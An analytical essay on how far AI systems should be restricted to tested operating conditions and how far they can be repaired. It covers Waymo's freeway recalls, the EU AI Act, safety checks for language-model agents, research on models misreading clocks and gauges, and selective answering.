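When a system leaves its permitted conditions, either a person or the system itself has to respond. ISO and SAE International (2021), in *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems*, call this response the fallback. The document, which is technically equivalent to J3016, sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 for none to 5 for full automation. At Level 3, the system does all the driving within its limits but relies on a person to take over when it asks. It should be able to keep driving for at least several seconds while the person gets ready. At Level 4, the system must be able to reach a "minimal risk condition"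 by itself, meaning a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash. For example, after a failure it might turn on its hazard lights, park on the shoulder and call for help.

ISO and SAE treat driving and the fallback as separate functions, and a system that can drive may be unable to perform the fallback. Testers therefore have to examine the fallback too. For instance, a car may stop in its lane and block the traffic behind it. The instrument reader's obvious fallback is to return no reading and call a person. That is fine during a monthly inspection, but if the gauge belongs to a boiler and nobody is on duty, the boiler is left unmonitored.

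### Testing again after each change

ISO calls for tests inside the limits, across the boundary and outside it. The tests outside check that the system refuses to start, since nobody expects it to do the task well there. A tester would show the instrument reader a thin needle and count a refusal as a pass, even if the system could have guessed the right number.

A change to the software can introduce new failures or leave the old one in place, so the tests have to be repeatable. In Waymo's school bus recall, for example, cars that had stopped or were stopping for a school bus set off again while its lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Waymo finished updating its fleet in November 2025. A year later, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update had worked, because most of the recorded incidents came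 after it, according to Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*.

The majority may be partly due to a longer period on the road and a growing fleet, so it doesn't prove that the update achieved nothing. Measuring the update's effect would require knowing how many stopped school buses the cars met before and after it, and how many they passed illegally. But the failure clearly didn't disappear, so it would have been too early to drop a restriction as soon as the update was installed.

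### Waymo and freeway construction zones

Waymo repeatedly restricted freeway driving in 2026 after its cars entered closed parts of freeways. According to the company's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones in six events on 11 and 19 April. A Waymo safety committee restricted freeway driving until the company had improved the cars' awareness of closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction. The committee restricted freeway driving again until engineers had found and dealt with the causes.

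Waymo said the software may have failed to recognise the construction zone, given too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway, or done both. The first would be a perception error and the second a bad decision. The restriction covered both, and Waymo could impose it before anyone knew the cause.

Waymo's June update improved its cars' recognition of construction zones, gave those zones more weight relative to other hazards, and made the cars slow down when they might be in one. The company also changed its operations to keep cars out of planned zones and to let remote staff help more if a car entered one anyway. Waymo began updating the 3,871 recalled vehicles on 16 June and began returning to freeways on 25 June.

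The failure recurred 19 weeks later, on 5 November, when three Waymo cars drove into a construction zone. The next day another tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic in San Francisco, according to The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*. The DMV imposed its freeway ban on 11 November. It will review the ban once Waymo provides evidence that the cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles, CBS News reports in *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Waymo also stopped its freeway service in other states. On 19 November it filed another recall over closed freeway lanes and was still working on a remedy, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

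Advocates of restriction can point out that Waymo lifted its own limits after making changes it considered sufficient, and that those changes weren't sufficient. The DMV now wants evidence before it lifts the ban, so the decision rests with an agency that doesn't lose money while the cars stay off the freeway.

The ban is also much wider than the failure. The cars had trouble with construction zones and emergency vehicles, but the ban covers every freeway in California. This makes sense because a narrower rule, such as "stay out of construction zones", would depend on the cars to recognise something they sometimes miss. Waymo can keep cars out of closures that somebody has entered on a map, but a crew may put out cones that aren't on it. Anyone can tell from a map which roads are freeways. A limit often has to follow a boundary that people can reliably detect, even if this rules out many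 places where the system works well.

It is hard to judge from the public record whether the wider ban does more good than harm. NHTSA's recall report lists the incidents but not the number of construction zones the cars handled correctly, so we can't calculate a failure rate. The Los Angeles Times, in *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026), found that Waymo's crash rate per million miles is falling, and Waymo claims that its cars cause fewer injuries than human drivers would. If that is true on freeways, a ban that sends passengers back to human drivers could cause some crashes while preventing others. Driving into a construction zone would still be unacceptable, but the risk of causing other crashes is a reason to make the limit no wider than the available means of detection require.

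Another recall that Waymo filed on 19 November involved a car that was following an officer's directions at an intersection when something briefly blocked its view of the officer. A collision followed. Waymo had already completed an update for this on 6 November. A developer can add such an event to the tests once it is on record, but the original list of conditions probably wouldn't have included it.

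### What the EU's AI Act asks for

The European Union's AI Act applies some of this thinking to systems it classes as high-risk, including certain systems used in medical devices and hiring. Article 9 requires providers to identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks from intended use and foreseeable misuse, take measures against them, and continue doing both throughout the system's life. Where technically feasible, providers must remove or reduce a risk through design before relying on warnings, so the Act emphasizes repairing systems as well as limiting their use.

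Under Article 13, the provider's instructions to the organisation that will use the system must state its intended purpose, the level of accuracy to expect, and any known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect that accuracy. If the instrument reader fell under the Act, its maker probably could not advertise 95% accuracy without disclosing the failures on round dials. Article 15 requires the system to reach an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness and to perform consistently over its life, and the instructions must declare the accuracy figures. The article does not specify what level is appropriate for reading a dial.

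Providers don't have to meet these duties yet. An amending law known as the Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to December 2027 for some high-risk systems and August 2028 for others.

### Extending the limits to language models

*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) proposes an operational design domain for language-model agents. In these agents, a language model plans and then acts by using software tools or controlling a machine. In the paper's example, a caregiver asks a service robot to visit Rooms 12, 15 and 18 before three o'clock, check on the residents and bring water if anyone needs it.

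The robot's plan must pass three checks. The first compares the plan with the caregiver's request and the home's policies, before the robot has looked at its surroundings. A plan that leaves out the water fails here. The second uses current information about the building to decide whether the robot may act there. The third runs continuously while the robot moves, to prevent collisions and excessive force. Bensalem and colleagues argue that no single filter could do all three jobs, because the information each one needs arrives at a different time. When the caregiver speaks, for example, nobody can know that a resident will step into the corridor ten minutes later.

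The second check includes the operational design domain, which covers the layout of the place, how well the robot can sense it, and circumstances such as the time of day and who is present. Cars have similar limits, to which Bensalem and colleagues add permissions and social rules, such as privacy. They also vary the agent's freedom within the domain by setting its level of autonomy, the tools it may use, and how long it may work before someone reviews its progress. The check blocks the visit to Room 15 because the room is closed for a clinical procedure. It allows the robot to use the corridor to Room 12 only below a set speed because the corridor is dim.

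They also describe how to combine the checks into one estimate of safety. Let *p*₁, *p*₂ and *p*₃ be the probabilities that each check's guarantee holds. The probability that all three hold is at least

*p*₁ + *p*₂ + *p*₃ − 2.

If each of the three guarantees holds with 99% probability, the robot is safe at least 97% of the time. This bound is cautious because it adds up the three failure rates as if no two failures ever coincided. The exact figure is the probability that the first guarantee holds, times the probability that the second holds given the first, times the probability that the third holds given both.

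Another of their formulas is wrong, however. It raises the cautious bound by adding the probability that each pair of guarantees fails together, but it doesn't subtract the probability that all three fail at once. Suppose that all three checks rely on the same language model and always fail together, in 10% of runs. The robot is then safe 90% of the time. The cautious bound is 70%, and adding 10% for each of the three pairs gives a lower bound of 100%. Bensalem and colleagues recognise that a shared model could cause such joint failures, but they expect these to make their estimates too pessimistic.

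The probabilities are also hard to measure. The same instruction can produce a different plan each time, and each step depends on the earlier ones, so the usual statistics for independent trials don't apply. If the developer replaces the language model, someone has to estimate all the probabilities again from new runs. The proposal comes from a position paper with illustrative numbers, and it would take a trial on a real robot to show whether the checks work.

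The main objection to extending these limits is that open-ended text has no obvious list of conditions. Rain can be measured in millimetres per hour and a needle's width in pixels, but nobody has a comparable scale for what a person might ask a language model. "The pump must stop" and "the pump must not stop" differ by one word and mean opposite things, while two long paragraphs with hardly a word in common can mean the same. Bensalem and colleagues concede that nobody can list all the possible failures of such agents in advance, and that there is no adequate measure of distance between meanings. Their operational design domain describes the building in detail and leaves the caregiver's wording to the first check.

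Advocates of restriction can respond by limiting what the system may do instead of what people may type. *Agentic Problem Frames* (2026) proposes a written specification that fixes three things at the design stage: the information an agent draws on, the tools it can use to change anything, and how its actions are verified and approved. Zhao's billing assistant is limited in a similar way, since it can read only a summary of the account and can't alter it. Ordinary software can enforce such limits no matter what the customer writes. The assistant might still give bad advice about a bill, but it couldn't issue a refund.

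Limiting where a system is used reduces the harm its errors can do without making them rarer. Suppose a company's assistant overlooks one of the 30 rules in the refund policy. The customer gets a wrong answer even though the question is about billing, the assistant has the account summary, and every action it takes is permitted. If the company knows that long policies cause these errors, it can cap their length or have a conventional program apply the rules. Some researchers argue that some reasoning failures are built into current models, in which case such a cap might have to stay for a long time. But if the errors follow no pattern that anyone can describe, the only limit left is a ban on refund questions. Bensalem and colleagues acknowledge that a sufficiently cautious check could pass certification by blocking every action. If a system for reading a factory's dials refused them all to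 avoid errors, a worker would have to read them instead.

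## The view that failures are temporary and should be repaired: clocks and gauges

Advocates of repair treat a documented failure as a reason to fix the AI system rather than send a worker to read the dials. Google DeepMind took this approach in April 2026, when it released a vision-language model for robots. In *Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6*, Graesser and Xu (2026) invite developers to send the company 10 to 50 labelled images of a specific failure mode so that it can work on the problem for later releases. A tester who has shown that thin needles cause misreadings already has such images from the test.

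A limit can also stay in force after the failure is gone. On one test of clock reading, GPT-5.2 scored 15% and GPT-5.4 scored 50.6%. A factory that took half a year to change its rules, as California did with Waymo's service area, might end up with rules for a model it no longer used. When a developer fixes the fault, every customer gets the fix at once.

Advocates of restriction would still want the new model tested before the limits are lifted, because they doubt that repairs work as well as they seem to. If a repair works only on the kinds of dial that the developer used for training, the model may seem fixed but still misread the factory's dials. Dial reading is a good case for checking whether repairs work, because researchers have measured the failure, found part of the cause and tried several repairs.

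### Telling the time

ClockBench, a test by the technologist Alek Safar, has 720 questions about 180 clock designs. When it launched in September 2025, the best of 11 models scored 13.3% and people scored 89.1%, according to The Decoder's *Even the best AI models can't reliably read the clock*. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* reports that by March 2026 the best model, GPT-5.4, had reached 50.6%, compared with 90.1% for people.

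This is a large improvement for six months, as advocates of repair would predict, but it may be slightly overstated. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, released in March 2025, scores 18.9% on the later leaderboard, so either the launch test left it out or the scoring has changed since.

The improvement also didn't reach every model. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 8.9% on the same leaderboard, although it ranked first among chat models in human voting that month. A model can evidently become very good at other tasks and stay bad at reading clocks, so waiting for a new release to fix the problem may take a long time.

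The models' errors were also large. Stanford HAI reports that when models misread a clock, their median error was between one and three hours, compared with three minutes for people.

Newer models have probably improved further, but it is unclear by how much. *Continuous Angular Control in Text-to-Image Generation via Geometric Token Encoding* (Güzelant, Sunagad and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 to read computer-generated pictures of clocks because both had done well on ClockBench, though it doesn't give their scores. It also used an older program built only to read clocks. On 960 pictures with times that weren't multiples of five minutes, such as 7:23, the program read the intended time in 77.6%, GPT-5.6 in 50.7% and Claude Opus 5 in 46.7%.

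None of the three knew the intended time, so if the program read that time from a picture, the picture almost certainly showed it. GPT-5.6 therefore misread at least a quarter of these clocks by more than a minute. On quarter hours, such as 7:15, it came much closer to the program, scoring 71.8% against 77.7%. The failure now seems limited to less common times.

### Why models misread dials

Lin, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Do Vision-Language Models Measure Up?*, tested 18 models on MeasureBench, a set of 2,442 questions about pressure gauges, rulers, water meters and other instruments. The set uses 1,272 real photographs and 1,170 computer-generated images. An answer counts as correct if it falls within a set range, such as 62 to 66 psi for a gauge that reads 64.

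The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, got 30.2% of the real images right. It named the correct unit 96.2% of the time but gave a correct value only 30.7% of the time. Its accuracy was 80.2% on digital displays, 31.5% on dials, 21.9% on straight scales such as rulers, and 3.8% on instruments that combine several kinds of display. These models are from 2025, so current ones would probably score higher, but the gap between digits and dials is the same one the invented instrument reader had.

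The models mostly knew how to read the instruments. Three of them correctly explained how to read an electricity meter with five small dials, then misread almost every pointer. A typical error was placing a needle one tick too far left, which turns 4.5 amps into 4.4. Models also miscounted the small ticks between two numbers. Sometimes two errors cancelled out, so a few of the correct answers came from wrong readings.

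Several attempts to improve the models' readings had little effect. Detailed instructions on how to read each type of instrument raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score by 1.6 percentage points and GPT-5's by 0.1. Lin and colleagues also let six models reason for up to 10,240 tokens before answering, which improved the results very little and sometimes made them worse. On ClockBench, the version of Qwen3-VL-235B trained to reason at length scored 14.4%, while the ordinary version scored 39.4%. A larger language model didn't help either. Qwen2.5-VL scored 14.6% with 7 billion parameters and 14.5% with 72 billion, and both versions have visual encoders of the same size.

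All of this suggests that the problem is in perception. It doesn't prove that the encoder loses information about the needle, since Veikherman and colleagues found that models often have the right visual evidence but fail to use it.

When a model can't make out the hands, it may fall back on a common answer. Qwen2.5-VL-72B answered "10:10" for 72.9% of the real clock images, although Lin and colleagues had avoided photographs of clocks showing 10:10. GPT-5 gave the same answer for 20.3% of them. The likely reason is that advertisers set clocks to 10:10 because it looks good, so that time is very common in the models' training images. The smaller Qwen2.5-VL-7B also favoured multiples of ten on other instruments.

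*How AIs Fail at Reading Clocks*, a post on an independent blog, reports that models read a pointer almost perfectly when its tip touched the numbers, but did much worse when it stopped short of them, as an hour hand does. They also confused the two hands when these were of similar length, but not when one was red and the other blue. If a more formal study confirms this, a factory could make some of its two-handed dials readable by painting the hands different colors, without changing the model.

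### Training on more examples

The obvious repair is to train the model on more dials, and this has had some success with drawings of ordinary clocks. Fu, González and colleagues (2025), in *Have Multimodal Large Language Models (MLLMs) Really Learned to Tell the Time*, found that GPT-4o consistently misread such drawings. After some extra training on them, it read new ones fairly well. The next model they tried, GPT-4.1, could read the drawings without this extra training, probably because OpenAI had added more clocks to its training data.

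The researchers then changed the clocks. One set had distorted faces, like the melting watches in Salvador Dalí's paintings, and another had thinner hands with arrowheads. They measured GPT-4.1's average error on 150 clocks of each kind, trained it on 300 more of each kind, and measured the error again.

| Clock | Average error before training | Average error after training |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3 min 52 s | 34 s |
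| Distorted face | 23 min 1 s | 13 min 4 s |
| Thin hands with arrowheads | 62 min 7 s | 48 min 14 s |

Training helped the model most on the clocks it already read best. Much of the remaining error came from confusing the hour hand with the minute hand. GPT-4.1 did this on 45 of the 144 thin-handed clocks that Fu and colleagues could classify, and even after training, its average error on those was more than two hours. It never confused the hands on the ordinary clocks, so it may have learned to tell them apart by thickness.

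Thin hands were not much harder for the model to see. When a clock had only one hand, the model misjudged the hand's direction by an average of 6.5° if it was normal and 8.1° if it was thin. The model's main difficulty was identifying and combining several hands. A tester who stopped at the "thin hands" failure mode would have led the developer to work on the wrong problem.

Stanford HAI describes a later version of the study that used 5,000 drawings for training instead of 300. Results improved on familiar styles, but the improvement didn't carry over to real photographs or unusual clocks. Fu and colleagues think that adding examples for every new variation won't scale. They still expect companies to fix clock reading soon, because clocks are easy to draw. They worry more about tasks such as reading medical scans, where nobody can generate thousands of correct examples with a short program.

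The gap between drawings and photographs also appears in MeasureBench. Lin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 3,900 generated images by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries answers and the training favours those that earn a reward. Nine-tenths of the reward was for a correct value and unit, and the rest for following the required format. Accuracy rose from 10.9% to 35.2% on generated test images but only from 14.6% to 19.7% on real ones. After training, the model answered 10:10 for 3.4% of real clock images, down from 23.7%, but it still got about four in five real images wrong.

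A more common training method, in which the model learns to reproduce the correct answers, did worse. It raised the model's score on generated images to 29.7% but lowered its score on real images from 14.6% to 12.5%. A developer who tested only on generated images would have thought the repair had worked and released a model that was worse at reading real ones.

### Teaching a model what stays the same

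More examples may not be enough if a model organises them in the wrong way. In *State Beyond Appearance*, Hu, Yu and colleagues (2026) ran what is in effect an invariance test. They generated clocks and gauges, then changed the camera angle and lighting without moving the hands. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the exact time for 6.3% of clocks in good conditions and 3.1% when the angle and lighting were both poor. For gauges, its accuracy fell from 13.8% to 8.7%.

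They also looked at the numbers that the visual encoder of a small open model, Qwen3-VL-4B, produced for each picture. Two pictures of the same reading in different light could produce very different numbers, while the numbers for 12:00 and 12:01 were hard to tell apart. The numbers seemed to depend more on how a picture looked than on what the dial read.

Their repair has three stages. The first trains the encoder on sets of three pictures: A and B show the same reading in different conditions, and C shows another reading. The training tries to reduce this penalty:

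max(0, *d*(A, B) − *d*(A, C) + *m*)

Here *d* is the distance between the encoder's outputs for two pictures, and *m* is a margin that grows with the difference between the readings. The penalty is zero only when C is at least *m* farther from A than B is. In the second stage, the model learns to write out the pointer's position before converting it into a reading. The third stage uses reinforcement learning with partial credit for near misses.

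After all three stages, the small model gave the exact time for 37.4% of clocks in good conditions, up from 5.1%, and for 20.0% in the worst conditions, up from 2.0%. That is far better than the much larger Gemini 3.1 Pro did. The repaired model read 77.6% of clocks to within five minutes in good conditions and 58.0% in the worst. Its exact accuracy still fell by nearly half when the angle and lighting got worse, so Hu and colleagues reduced the model's sensitivity to appearance but did not remove it.

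The order of the stages mattered. The third stage, partial credit, did nothing for the original model when used alone, and Lin and colleagues also found that partial credit made no difference in their training. When it followed the first two stages, it raised accuracy on clocks in the worst conditions from 11.0% to 20.0%. A developer who had tried only that stage might have concluded that the fault could not be repaired.

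On MeasureBench, the repaired model's accuracy rose from 12.0% to 28.5% on real dials but only from 10.1% to 13.1% on generated ones. Lin and colleagues saw the reverse. One reason may be that Hu and colleagues used 1,273 real photographs of dials from the web in the third stage. MeasureBench also includes photographs from the web, and any overlap between the two sets would make the repair look better than it is. Accuracy on digital displays and straight scales hardly changed, so the repair was specific to dials. A factory with both dials and sight glasses (windows that show the level of a liquid) would need a separate repair for each.

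### Drawing a requested time

Image generators have a matching fault. They can draw a convincing clock, but it seldom shows the time the user asked for. Güzelant and colleagues asked four generators for clocks showing various times, and fewer than 1% of the clocks had both hands within 6° of the right position. Many showed 10:10 instead. In a separate check of newer generators, 10:10 appeared on 48% of the readable clocks from Flux.2 and 47% of those from Google's Nano Banana.

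To repair the fault, Güzelant and colleagues replaced the description of the time in the prompt with tokens made from the sine and cosine of each hand's angle. Sines and cosines suit a clock face because their values are close for 359° and 1°, which point in nearly the same direction although the numbers are far apart. They then trained Stable Diffusion 2.1, an old open image generator, on about 10,000 pictures of clocks. Human readers judged that 75.3% of the clocks it drew afterwards had both hands in the right place.

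The same generator, trained with the times written as ordinary text, stayed below 1%. The extra pictures did not help until the generator also had a better way to represent an angle. This encourages advocates of repair, because a fairly small change corrected a fault that had survived several generations of models. But nobody can promise a date for a repair, because the developer first has to find the right change.

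The repair was somewhat unpredictable. Three training runs that differed only in their random starting point averaged 72.4%, with a standard deviation of 10.7 points. The scores varied mostly because some versions swapped the hour and minute hands more often than others. Test results from one trained version are therefore a limited guide to how the next will perform, even if the developer makes no deliberate changes.

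Güzelant and colleagues also used the same method to draw a requested fraction of a pizza. The generator sometimes drew a thin slice when they asked for a whole pizza, because an empty circle and a full circle have the same sine and cosine. Adding the fraction as an extra number fixed the whole pizzas but made very small slices much too large. They kept the original method and left the problem for later work.

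### Zooming, pointing and calculating

Google DeepMind developed its repair for an industrial customer. Boston Dynamics makes Spot, a robot that can visit the instruments in a plant and photograph them. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 reads the instruments in the photographs, including round pressure gauges, level indicators and digital displays.

It can do so with tools, in a process the company calls agentic vision. The model first zooms in on the gauge, which helps with thin needles. If a gauge takes up a fifth of the picture's width, enlarging it to fill the frame widens a three-pixel needle to 15 pixels, although it can't add detail the camera never recorded. The model then marks points on the image, such as the tip of the needle and the ticks on either side, and writes a short program to calculate the proportions. Finally, it uses general knowledge to interpret the result, for instance to work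 out the unit.

On a dial with evenly spaced ticks, the calculation is simple:

reading = lowest value + (needle angle / full angle of the scale) × (highest value − lowest value)

If the scale runs from 0 to 10 bar over 270°, a needle 108° from zero reads 4 bar. The program won't get the arithmetic wrong, but its answer depends on the points the model locates. If the model places the tip of the needle 3° too far round, the reading is off by about 0.1 bar.

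Graesser and Xu report that the previous version, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, read 23% of instruments correctly and Gemini 3.0 Flash, a general model, read 67%. Version 1.6 read 86% without the tools and 93% with them. The tools halved the remaining errors, but most of the progress since version 1.5 came from changes to the model itself, which the announcement doesn't explain. Some press reports give a figure of 98%, which isn't in the announcement.

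These numbers come from the company's own test and aren't comparable with MeasureBench's. Graesser and Xu don't say how many images they used or how close a reading had to be to count as correct. Scores on dial reading vary widely from test to test. The Decoder notes that GPT-4o got 54.8% on a Chinese test of clocks and gauges a year before the best model on ClockBench got 13.3%. The mix of instruments matters too, because easy digital displays can raise the overall score even when a model fails on dials.

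Still, a rise from 23% to 93% on the same test is hard to dismiss. Version 1.5 also scored only 15% on ClockBench, an outside test, which is further evidence that the old model had the fault. A score for version 1.6 on ClockBench or MeasureBench would show how much of the repair carries over to instruments that Google DeepMind didn't choose.

### Seven per cent in a plant

If Spot reads 300 gauges a day in a plant and its 93% accuracy holds there, it will get 21 readings wrong each day, compared with 231 for the old version. Some of these will be off by a single tick, which may not matter. The announcement gives only the share of correct readings, so a plant manager can't tell whether the typical error is small, like the three minutes by which people misread a clock, or large, like the three hours by which models do.

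Suppose that three of the 300 gauges show a real problem and that any misreading of those three hides it. The robot will miss a problem about once every five days. It will also misread about 21 healthy gauges a day, and if a third of those misreadings look like problems, it will raise seven false alarms for every three real ones. That is tolerable if someone checks the gauge in person, but it would be a poor basis for shutting down equipment automatically. Marco da Silva, who runs the Spot business at Boston Dynamics, expects instrument reading and other improvements to let the robot react to problems "completely autonomously". That would require either a much lower error rate or a second check before the robot acts.

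Advocates of repair can fairly reply that people misread gauges too, and that in many plants the gauges a robot checks daily would otherwise be checked by a person once a month. A robot that misses a problem on Monday has another chance to catch it on Tuesday. If its errors were independent, the chance of misreading the same gauge two days in a row would be 0.07 × 0.07, or about 0.5%.

But errors that belong to a failure mode aren't independent. If the robot misreads the same 21 gauges every day because they have thin needles or hang at an awkward angle, a second visit won't help. The plant can have someone read all 300 gauges once, compare the results with the robot's, and take the gauges it misreads off its round until the next version arrives. This restriction is small, and the plant can lift it gauge by gauge as the repairs come in. A single comparison works less well if the robot reads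 a gauge correctly in the morning and misreads it when the afternoon sun hits the glass. Hu and colleagues' results on lighting and camera angle suggest that a plant should expect some of this, so its comparison would have to cover different times of day.

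## The view that failures are too irregular for fixed limits

Once a plant's operators know that sunlight on the glass causes misreadings, they can write a rule about sunlight. Advocates of checking doubt that most language model failures can be tied to a condition like this. They think a model may answer a hundred easy questions, get the next one wrong, and then solve a problem that would defeat most people, so a list of permitted uses would allow many failures and forbid many uses that would have gone well. They would rather have the system decline to answer when its confidence is low.

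### Errors on easy questions

Much of the argument rests on *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (2024), in which Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues tested 32 GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM models released between 2020 and 2023. The questions covered five areas, including addition, anagrams and science. The researchers scored each question's difficulty by using a survey to estimate the percentage of people who would fail it. The estimate was 18% for unscrambling "efe" and 35% for adding 24,427 and 7,120.

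The models made more errors on questions that people find harder, so their errors weren't random. But Zhou and colleagues found almost no level of difficulty below which a model could be trusted completely. No LLaMA model got 60% of the easiest questions right. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5-turbo mainly on questions of medium and high difficulty, with no clear gain on easy ones. Zhou and colleagues also describe models that can add 50-digit numbers but fail at "Add 3913 and 92", then succeed when the user types "3913 + 92 =".

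This makes limits harder to write, because "easy questions only" is the obvious rule for a cautious company. Advocates of restriction can fairly reply that a limit works, even if it allows some errors, as long as the failure rate inside it is low enough for the use. GPT-4, for example, was almost perfect on science questions up to medium difficulty.

Zhou and colleagues also separated wrong answers from "avoidant" ones, in which a model declines or gives a non-answer. The early models avoided many questions. Models trained to follow instructions avoided far fewer, and gave both more right answers and more wrong ones. GPT-4 avoided almost none. The models generally didn't decline more often as the questions got harder, so users had no warning that they were nearing the limits of what a model could do. One likely cause is that developers had trained the models not to hedge.

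These results are now dated. The study left out models that reason at length or use outside tools, which Zhou and colleagues thought might behave differently. In a later document, they collected dozens of similar failures from newer models, including o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These examples show that the problems still existed in late 2024, but not how common they were, because the examples were hand-picked.

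### Where newer models fail

If models failed on the same problems as people, a user could at least guess which answers to distrust. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) found something close to this on 160 problems that ask for the best explanation of some evidence. People were right 48.7% of the time on problems that at least three-quarters of the models failed, and 84.6% of the time on problems that at least three-quarters of the models solved. The correlation between people's accuracy and the models' average accuracy was 0.67. However, averaging over many models hides differences between them, and a company usually deploys only one. The correlation for DeepSeek-R1 alone was 0.53.

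The match was much weaker for V-JEPA2, a model that predicts physical events in videos. In *Human-Level Accuracy, Non-Human Strategies* (2026), the correlation between difficulty for people and difficulty for the model was only 0.38, which leaves about 86% of the variation in the model's difficulty unexplained. The model was often confident where people were unsure. Yet the models in the study shared more errors with one another than with people. On average, two models both failed 41% of the items that at least one of them failed, compared with 26% for a model and people.

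Errors can look irregular to a user and still follow a pattern. People who rely on their sense of which tasks are easy will be surprised, but a tester who compares many results may find the condition under which the errors occur. That favours written limits, provided that someone does the testing and people can describe the pattern in words.

*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026) tested 12 models on everyday questions with a trap, like the one in its title, where walking means leaving the car behind. How natural a question sounded had almost no relation to how many models got it wrong (a correlation of −0.06), so a company couldn't screen out the traps by looking for odd wording. Claude Opus 4.7 also failed on different questions from the others. All five of the least similar pairs of models included it, while weaker open models tended to fail on the same questions. A list of dangerous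 questions compiled from other models would therefore have predicted Opus 4.7's failures poorly.

The pattern of failures can also change with the amount of computation a model uses for reasoning. *KCSAT-ML* (2026) tested models on ten years of mathematics questions from South Korea's university entrance exam and found that giving them more computation changed which questions they solved as well as how many. A company that tests a model at one level of effort and then chooses a lower one may find failures in new places.

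Even in an identical setting, a model's results can vary. *Beyond accuracy: evaluating the reliability of large language models for medical assessment* (2026) ran 12 models three times each on an assessment-automation task. Several made no errors when they finished the task but failed completely on at least one run. Because the task was the same each time, no condition on the input could separate the good runs from the bad ones. However, a run that fails to finish is easy to notice and repeat, which makes it a smaller problem than a wrong answer that looks finished.

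### One model, different users

Zhao argues that reliability is a property of a model and a user together. The argument starts from ordinary software, where the chance of failure depends on what a person sends the program. People also have different needs, so a tone that one customer accepts may count as a failure for another. A failure rate therefore means little unless we know whose requests it covers and what counts as a failure.

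Robustness failures make language models' errors even more irregular. Two people who ask a model for the same thing in different words can get different results, whereas a calculator that ignores spaces treats "17+25" and "17 + 25" as the same sum.

Zhao presents no new data and relies on earlier studies. In one, GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one reading test and 55.2% on another. A user would get about 87% right answers if nine in ten of their questions resembled the first test, but about 59% if nine in ten resembled the second. In another study, changing only the prompt's format moved LLaMA-2-13B's accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. That model is old and small, and the figure is the largest difference found, so it is a poor guide to what a typical user would see.

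A newer test suggests that wording still matters, though much less for strong models. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025) compares ordinary accuracy with a stricter score that requires success on ten closely related versions of an instruction. On word-count instructions, GPT-5 fell from 96.0% on ordinary accuracy to 88.0% on the stricter score, and Qwen3-32B fell from 83.1% to 40.0%. On another kind of instruction, Qwen3-32B fell from 69.2% to 12.0%.

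These drops are smaller than chance alone would produce, even though they look like evidence of irregularity. If GPT-5 failed 4% of the time at random, it would pass all ten versions of an instruction only 66% of the time (0.96¹⁰). It passed all ten 88% of the time, so its failures must cluster on certain instructions. Qwen3-32B's 40.0% is also well above the 16% that random failures would give. Some of what a user takes for bad luck with wording may be a failure mode that nobody has described yet.

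Companies that deploy a model also change it. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) trained several models to sound warmer and found that this raised the chance of a wrong answer by an average of 7.4 percentage points, including 4.9 points on general trivia and 8.6 on medical questions. Two companies could start with the same model and end up with different error rates because one of them trained it to sound warmer. Zhao considers such changes reasons to test again, as are changes to the hidden instructions, filters and documents a service uses.

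All this makes a universal list of safe uses implausible, because no developer could cover every customer's questions, phrasing and configuration. But Zhao's own conclusion is closer to bounded deployment than to abandoning limits. Each claim of reliability should name a group of users, a version of the service and a kind of failure, and should lapse when any of these changes. A company with one billing assistant could do that. It would be much harder for the developer of a chatbot that people use for everything, and the case for judging answers individually is strongest there.

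### Letting the system decline

In selective answering, a system answers only when its confidence is above a threshold, and the remaining questions go to a person or another method. Confidence can be a percentage the model outputs, or a number calculated from the probabilities it assigned to the words it produced. A company can also estimate confidence by asking the same question several times and checking whether the answers agree.

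Suppose a company's assistant answers 1,000 questions and gets 100 wrong. The company withholds the 200 answers with the lowest confidence, which include 70 of the errors. Of the 800 answers that customers receive, 30 are wrong, or 3.75%. Now suppose that confidence is unrelated to correctness. The 200 withheld answers then contain about 20 errors, which leaves about 80 among the other 800, or 10%, the same error rate as before. The company has extra work to do on 200 questions, and the answers customers receive are no more reliable.

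This approach has the advantage that nobody needs to know what the 70 errors have in common. They could come from long policies, trick questions or unlucky wordings. But in the better case, the company also withholds 130 correct answers, so a person spends time on questions the assistant had already answered correctly. A lower threshold would save some of that time but let more errors through.

Developers can train models to decline to answer. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) gives small models a reward for falling back instead of answering. In one experiment, this reward was 0.4. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, answering is worthwhile only when the chance of being right is above 40%. Raising the reward to 0.8 would raise that threshold to 80%, which would be more appropriate for a boiler than for an office thermometer.

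A rival method in the same work, called RLCR, rewards both right answers and accurate confidence. Accurate confidence is commonly measured by the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome, with a right answer counted as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower is better, so an answer given with 90% confidence adds 0.01 if right and 0.81 if wrong. When the researchers trained a model with 4 billion parameters this way, its Brier score on competition mathematics generally improved throughout, but its accuracy peaked early and then declined. The Brier score can improve while accuracy falls because even a model that was always wrong would score perfectly if it always stated 0% confidence. A buyer therefore needs to know how many questions a system still answers correctly, as well as how accurate its confidence is.

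### Whether models know when they are wrong

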